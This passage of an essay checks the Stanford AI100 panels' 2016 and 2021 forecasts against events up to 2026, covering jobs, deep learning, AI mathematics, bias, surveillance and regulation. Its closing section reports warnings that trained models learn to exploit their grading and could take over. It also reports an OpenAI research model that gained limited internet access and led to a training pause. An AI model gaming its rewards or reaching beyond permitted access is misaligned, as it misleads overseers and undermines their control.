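Erik Brynjolfsson, who had been on the 2016 panel, and his colleagues Chandar and Chen tried to separate these explanations in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using records from the largest US payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The gap remained when they compared workers within the same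 firm, so trouble at particular companies cannot explain all of it. The losses were concentrated where people mainly use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, now also tracks such trends on public dashboards, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

Other economists found little or no effect. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly the mix of US occupations had changed since ChatGPT appeared. The mix was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet spread, and the trend had started before ChatGPT. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. It found no significant effect of AI chatbots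 on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

These results conflict less than they seem to. People in their early twenties in highly exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so a 13% drop among them would barely change the overall mix of occupations. Denmark also has different labor laws and did not have the same boom and bust in technology hiring. The main dispute is whether AI caused the drop in the US. The within-firm comparison is evidence that it did, but a firm that expects hard times may stop hiring juniors in some departments before others, and those departments could happen to be the exposed ones. The studies mostly cover a period before companies could hand long tasks to AI agents, so none of them shows how agents affect employment now.

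There is better evidence that AI helps with particular tasks. The studies in UNU's summary found productivity gains of about 14% to 15% in customer support and 26% in software development, with smaller gains in work that needs deeper reasoning. This fits the first panel's view that tasks would change first. AI's effect on whole companies is less clear. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the third panel's judgment that AI "is not yet paying its way".

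The first panel had also predicted that AI would make everyone richer by lowering the cost of goods and services. It warned in a footnote that measures of economic output would not capture much of this gain, and suggested looking at consumer surplus, the difference between what people are willing to pay for something and what they actually pay. UNU put the US surplus from generative AI at $172 billion, or about $500 per resident, up 54% in a year. That supports the prediction of broad benefits, although an average does not show how evenly people share them, and free tools do not replace the income of people who lose their jobs.

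Both panels' expectation of gradual change still looks reasonable for the workforce as a whole, but the order of events has been more surprising. The 2016 panel named taxi and truck drivers as the clearest case for replacement and expected large losses of cognitive jobs in the long run. Ten years later, the strongest signs of trouble are among young programmers and other entry-level office workers, while most US cities still have no driverless taxis.

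## What did the panel revise about AI research and social harms?

Programmers felt the effects of AI early because software had become good at language, including computer code. The 2016 report had said that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had transformed computer vision and was making "significant inroads" into speech and language. That statement was on track and, if anything, too modest. The annotators commented in 2021 that these inroads had become some of the most dramatic advances in AI, and gave the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI program that could write news stories, poems and code.

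GPT-3 learned by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. The text contains the right answers, so nobody has to label examples by hand. The trained network can then translate, summarize or answer questions with little or no further training. This undercut another 2016 statement, that each AI application requires years of specialized research and "careful, unique construction". That statement described AI fairly in 2016 but was a poor guide to the next ten years. The annotators commented on the sentence next to it, about the absence of "general purpose" AI, but not on the statement itself.

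The first panel also expected researchers to focus more on "human-aware" systems, which are designed around the characteristics of the people who work with them. According to the annotators, collaborative systems had received less attention and had fewer flashy successes than deep learning, partly because "they include people, and people are complicated". The annotators still expected more funding and effort to go into these systems, so this forecast counts as delayed.

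Recent work on the equations of fluid flow includes examples with and without collaboration between people and AI. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that in September 2026, about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, though credit for the method is disputed. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that needs no outside force, having relied heavily on AI. Terence Tao (2026) described the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. People and AI can evidently work together on hard problems, but largely through general-purpose models rather than the specially designed partners that the first panel had in mind.

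### Was deep learning running out?

The second panel's boldest statement about research was that "the recent dominance of deep learning may be coming to an end". It was joining an old argument. Richard Sutton, a leading researcher on learning by trial and error, had written in 2019 that general methods which exploit more computation win in the long run. Rodney Brooks replied that every success had also needed a great deal of human ingenuity. The panel thought the field had swung between these views for decades, and that general methods were now reaching several limits:

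| Limit | The panel's reasoning in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Computation | Processing power no longer doubles every two years or so |
| Model size | Computation in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, which could not continue |
| Energy | Large models have environmental costs, although data centers were becoming more efficient |
| Data | Deep learning may need thousands or millions of examples, but surgeons have performed only a few hundred heart-lung transplants |
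| Brittleness | Changing one pixel can make a program mistake a bus for a banana |
| Meaning | A translation program does not consider why a keyboard can be "dead" but not "alive" |

The 2021 panel expected these limits to push researchers back toward components that experts design by hand. This view had changed little since 2016, when the earlier panel predicted a "reemergence" of traditional AI for much the same reason. The annotators agreed with that prediction.

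The panel was right about the arithmetic of model size. Doubling every three and a half months for five years would mean growth of more than 100,000-fold. Growth has been slower than that, but still very fast. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, or grows about a hundredfold in five years. Chip sales and training runs are different measures, but the comparison shows a weakness in the panel's argument, which is that a slower rate of growth can still be enough for large advances when a faster one is impossible to sustain.

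However, the panel's chapter on grand challenges also cited research showing that performance improves in a regular way as models and data sets grow. It reported that "many" believed major advances would require programs to transfer what they learn to new tasks, which the panel thought would probably mean combining neural networks with logic. Five years on, the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are still deep neural networks, so the suggestion that deep learning's dominance was ending looks mistaken.

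The panel is easiest to defend on its more moderate conclusion, that researchers would need both general and specialized methods "as well as ever faster processors and bigger data". It thought the most progress over the next decade might come from neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. Current AI systems do use search engines, run ordinary programs and send their proofs to checkers such as Lean, which test every step against fixed logical rules. About 45% of the mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with code for such checking, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). These combinations are hybrids of a kind, and the panel's ten-year forecast still has five years to run.

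But the neural network comes up with most of the ideas in them. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, published by Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026), reports that Anthropic settled this decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces with an argument that its model found and its researchers confirmed, and that a formal version passed the proof checkers. A proof checker also applies the same rules to every branch of mathematics, so it is not much like the specialized, expert-designed components that the panel expected to return.

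The computer scientist Mike Wooldridge led AI100's third panel, according to Stanford HAI's *Mike Wooldridge the AI 100*. Before publication, AI100 advertised the panel's report with the slogan "Inside the scaling era". Scaling means making models and their training larger, an approach the 2021 panel thought was reaching its limits. The slogan is hard to reconcile with that view, though it isn't a formal verdict on it.

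SRI reported that Ray Perrault, who co-chairs the AI Index, said the recent pace of change "isn't something we could have anticipated". That partly excuses the 2021 panel, since few people foresaw all of it. But the scaling research the panel cited was a reason to give more weight to the possibility of such rapid change.

### Mathematical discovery

In 1988 the AI pioneer Raj Reddy proposed a list of grand challenges for the field. The 2021 panel judged that computers had met several of them, including world-class chess, but that mathematical discovery remained open. This was correct at the time, and the panel did not predict how long it would stay true. The nearest milestone it described was for a computer program to win a gold medal at the International Math Olympiad, a high-school contest, with solutions that a computer could check within ten minutes.

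By late 2026, AI had gone far beyond contest problems. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on standard approximate solutions is extremely hard. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the proof contained a completely new construction. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. In *VP ≠ VNP*, Lance Fortnow (2026) called the result the year's most important in computational complexity "for now".

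Some of these did not come from long, specialized projects. OpenAI gave one unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The model solved or made progress on 372, or about 9%. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 resulting manuscripts a day later because of a sign error, so the output still needs checking. Even so, the range of problems is strong evidence that such networks can do more than repeat their training data.

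A footnote in the 2021 report set a higher bar than solving open problems. A program would have to come up with a new and interesting conjecture and then prove it in a way people understand. People had posed the Unique Games Conjecture and VP ≠ VNP. Solving them shows that AI can discover proofs, but is weaker evidence that it can choose questions worth asking.

### General AI and the physical world

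Both panels said that general AI, with the flexibility of human intelligence, did not exist. The second panel added that AI might never gain common sense or general intelligence "without being more tightly coupled to the physical world". It qualified this claim with "perhaps" in the chapter, but wrote in the report's opening summary that AI will "likely" remain very far from human abilities without this connection. The panel reasoned that people understand causes, objects and everyday situations partly through experience, and it was unsure whether a program could learn enough about them from text alone.

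Programs without bodies have since reached expert level at some demanding work. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got the right final answer on 49. These were well-defined problems, which are easier to test than open-ended research.

The models do worse on messier work. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that none of six recent models met the group's standard for its own employees on any task drawn from its work. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. These results support the panel's view that AI would still lack some human abilities. They don't clearly support its explanation, because nothing in these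 failures suggests that the models needed more experience of handling objects.

Robots are a better test of that explanation, and there are still no capable home robots. Yet general-purpose language models can now control a simulated humanoid, and the best model in Artificial Analysis's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. A simulation is much easier to handle than a cluttered kitchen, but the result suggests that general training can provide some physical skill, whereas the panel had expected contact with the physical world to come first. AI is no longer "very far from human abilities" in mathematics or physics, though robots may still be when it comes to tidying a house.

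### Trust and bias

On social questions, the second panel changed its priorities more often than its predictions. Three months after publication, Littman said the report reflected a shift in public conversation from excitement about AI to concern about its fair and ethical use, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social, ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021). Littman and colleagues wrote that the 2016 report often balanced possible harms against a better future that "careful deployment" could bring, but that many of these harms were "no longer hypothetical".

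The revision about trust was mainly a change of values. In 2016, the panel wanted agencies to build trust with low-resource communities so that AI could help them. The annotators objected that this makes it sound as though the main obstacle is persuading people to accept the technology. They wanted to involve people from the start to give them good reasons to trust the result. The two panels differed less than the annotation implies, because the first had also wanted people to understand AI systems and "participate in their use", though it said less about participating in their design.

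The 2016 panel called it a "deep technical challenge" to keep bias out of the data behind AI decisions, though it recognized that designers' choices could matter too. The 2021 panel's annotators put much more weight on those choices and thought technical solutions could address only part of the problem. The designers of the Optum healthcare algorithm, for example, had chosen the wrong thing to predict. The panel also mentioned an audit of a program for screening job applications, which found that the program linked good performance most strongly to being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school. Removing sex and race from the data would not remove such stand-ins for them, and cultures also disagree about what counts as fair.

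This weakened the 2016 panel's hope that careful use of AI might reduce discrimination overall. That panel had reasoned that programs are "inherently more easily audited than humans". The annotators agreed that programs are easier to inspect, but pointed out that people can be asked for their reasons. Research on explainable AI had made slow progress, and many learned systems seemed to have no meaningful justification for their decisions.

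That doubt has held up fairly well. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has had more success translating internal activity into text, but does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The first panel's view also has some support, since an auditor was able to discover that the hiring program preferred people named Jared, a bias few human managers would admit to.

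### Surveillance and techno-solutionism

The first panel predicted that by 2030 the typical North American city would "rely heavily" on AI for public safety, including surveillance cameras, drones and predictive policing, which uses software to estimate where crimes will happen and who may commit them. The panel worried that police might target innocent people, but thought that careful deployment could make policing less biased.

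The second panel described AI surveillance as already widespread around the world and gave far more attention to its harms. It cited a 2016 case study of PredPol, a program that predicts when and where crimes will occur. In the US city studied, the program predicted a disproportionate number of crimes in areas with more non-white and low-income residents. Such predictions can reinforce themselves, because police record more crimes where they patrol more often, and the new records then seem to justify more patrols.

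The forecast of growing use was on track, at least in direction, although worldwide examples are weak evidence about a typical North American city. The hoped-for improvement in detecting crimes on video was delayed. The annotators explained that such events are very rare, so programs lack realistic examples to learn from. Their alarm about surveillance was a change of emphasis based on experience, and also partly a judgment about the police. They described limits on police use of facial recognition as "progress" and attributed them to distrust of law enforcement rather than of AI, so more accurate software would not remove that distrust.

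The annotators called the 2016 sentence about parking problems becoming obsolete a possible example of techno-solutionism, the view that AI is a cure-all when it is only a tool. People who hold this view treat social problems as purely technical and overlook a solution's effects elsewhere. A self-driving car can drop its owner at the office, but it then has to park somewhere else or keep driving. The 2016 panel had already imagined cars going off to park at a distance, in a passage about cities losing income from parking tickets, so the criticism fits the sentence better than the whole report.

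The first panel thought media conglomerates could conceivably act as "Big Brothers", controlling the ideas and online experiences that people encounter, and wondered whether society would "prevent their emergence". Beside those words, the annotators wrote, "Arguably, they emerged", referring to such conglomerates rather than to the harms of AI in general.

If the annotators were right, a danger the first panel had considered possible became real within five years. The qualifier "arguably" is needed because recommending what people see is not the same as controlling their ideas. The 2021 panel's main evidence concerned social networks that spread misinformation or show people only a narrow range of views. In its chapter on entertainment, the first panel had worried more that these networks would replace time spent with other people.

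### Did the panels disagree about regulation?

The annotators said that the second panel gave less attention to "removing impediments" and more to oversight that would limit harm. This is true of the two reports in general, since the first panel had warned that inappropriate regulation would be a "tragic mistake" and wanted to remove "overbearing" obstacles in healthcare. But the words the annotators quoted are a bad example, because they come from a passage about removing impediments to research on the fairness, security, privacy and social effects of AI. The first panel worried that laws on hacking and copyright might stop academics and journalists from examining companies' systems. Removing those impediments would have made oversight easier, and the annotators themselves endorsed the recommendation elsewhere.

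In another comment, the annotators said that the reports "agree in broad strokes", because both support smart regulation and oppose uninformed regulation. Few people would disagree with that, so it is weak evidence of which rules either panel would support. The details are better evidence of agreement. The first panel cited research finding that strict, detailed privacy rules in Spain and France encouraged companies to do the minimum, while broader goals with tough transparency requirements worked better in Germany and the United States. The annotators regretted that recent debate had ignored this concern.

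The panels differed more on how far governments should go in regulating AI. The first panel agreed that attempts to regulate "AI" in general would be misguided, because the risks vary so much between uses. The second saw possible advantages in rules that apply across industries, but thought it was too early to formulate them. It also called international oversight of social media "essential". AI100's *Conclusions* added that government institutions were "still behind the curve". This was a change in policy preferences, so neither position can be scored as a forecast.

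### The threat to humankind

The first panel wrote in its executive summary that it had found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It explained that nobody had built machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent, or was likely to in the near future. The overview went further, saying that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible. None of the 73 annotations is about these statements, though the annotators did comment on the phrase "potentially profound positive impacts" in the same paragraph of the executive summary.

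The panel came closest to the subject in a comment on the first page, where the 2016 preface mentions systems "compatible with human cognition". The phrase reminded them of *Human Compatible*, AI researcher Stuart Russell's 2019 book about how to give powerful AI systems objectives consistent with human values. They thought the preface probably meant something more practical, systems that work well with people, but suggested that designing AI to augment human intelligence instead of replacing it might also be a first step toward keeping powerful systems under control.

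In the main text of the 2021 report, the panel wrote that losing meaningful control of AI becomes more concerning as it grows more capable and more embedded in society. The panel mentioned research on making systems rely less on objectives that people can easily specify wrongly. It then turned to "subtler dangers at present", such as bias and misinformation, which take up most of the chapter.

Some leading researchers now regard loss of control as urgent. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reported on lectures in Toronto that November, where Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, spoke of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The concern is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they learn to exploit the grading. This is a version of the problem with objectives that the 2021 panel mentioned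 briefly. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make deep learning possible, said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

Two researchers' warnings do not establish how likely a takeover is or show that the first panel was wrong to see no *imminent* threat in 2016. No takeover has occurred in the ten years since. The panel's reassurance about the near future is less convincing now, because companies build agents that pursue goals through long tasks. OpenAI (2026), in *Managing frontier AI risk*, disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days that autumn, after a research model gained limited internet access.
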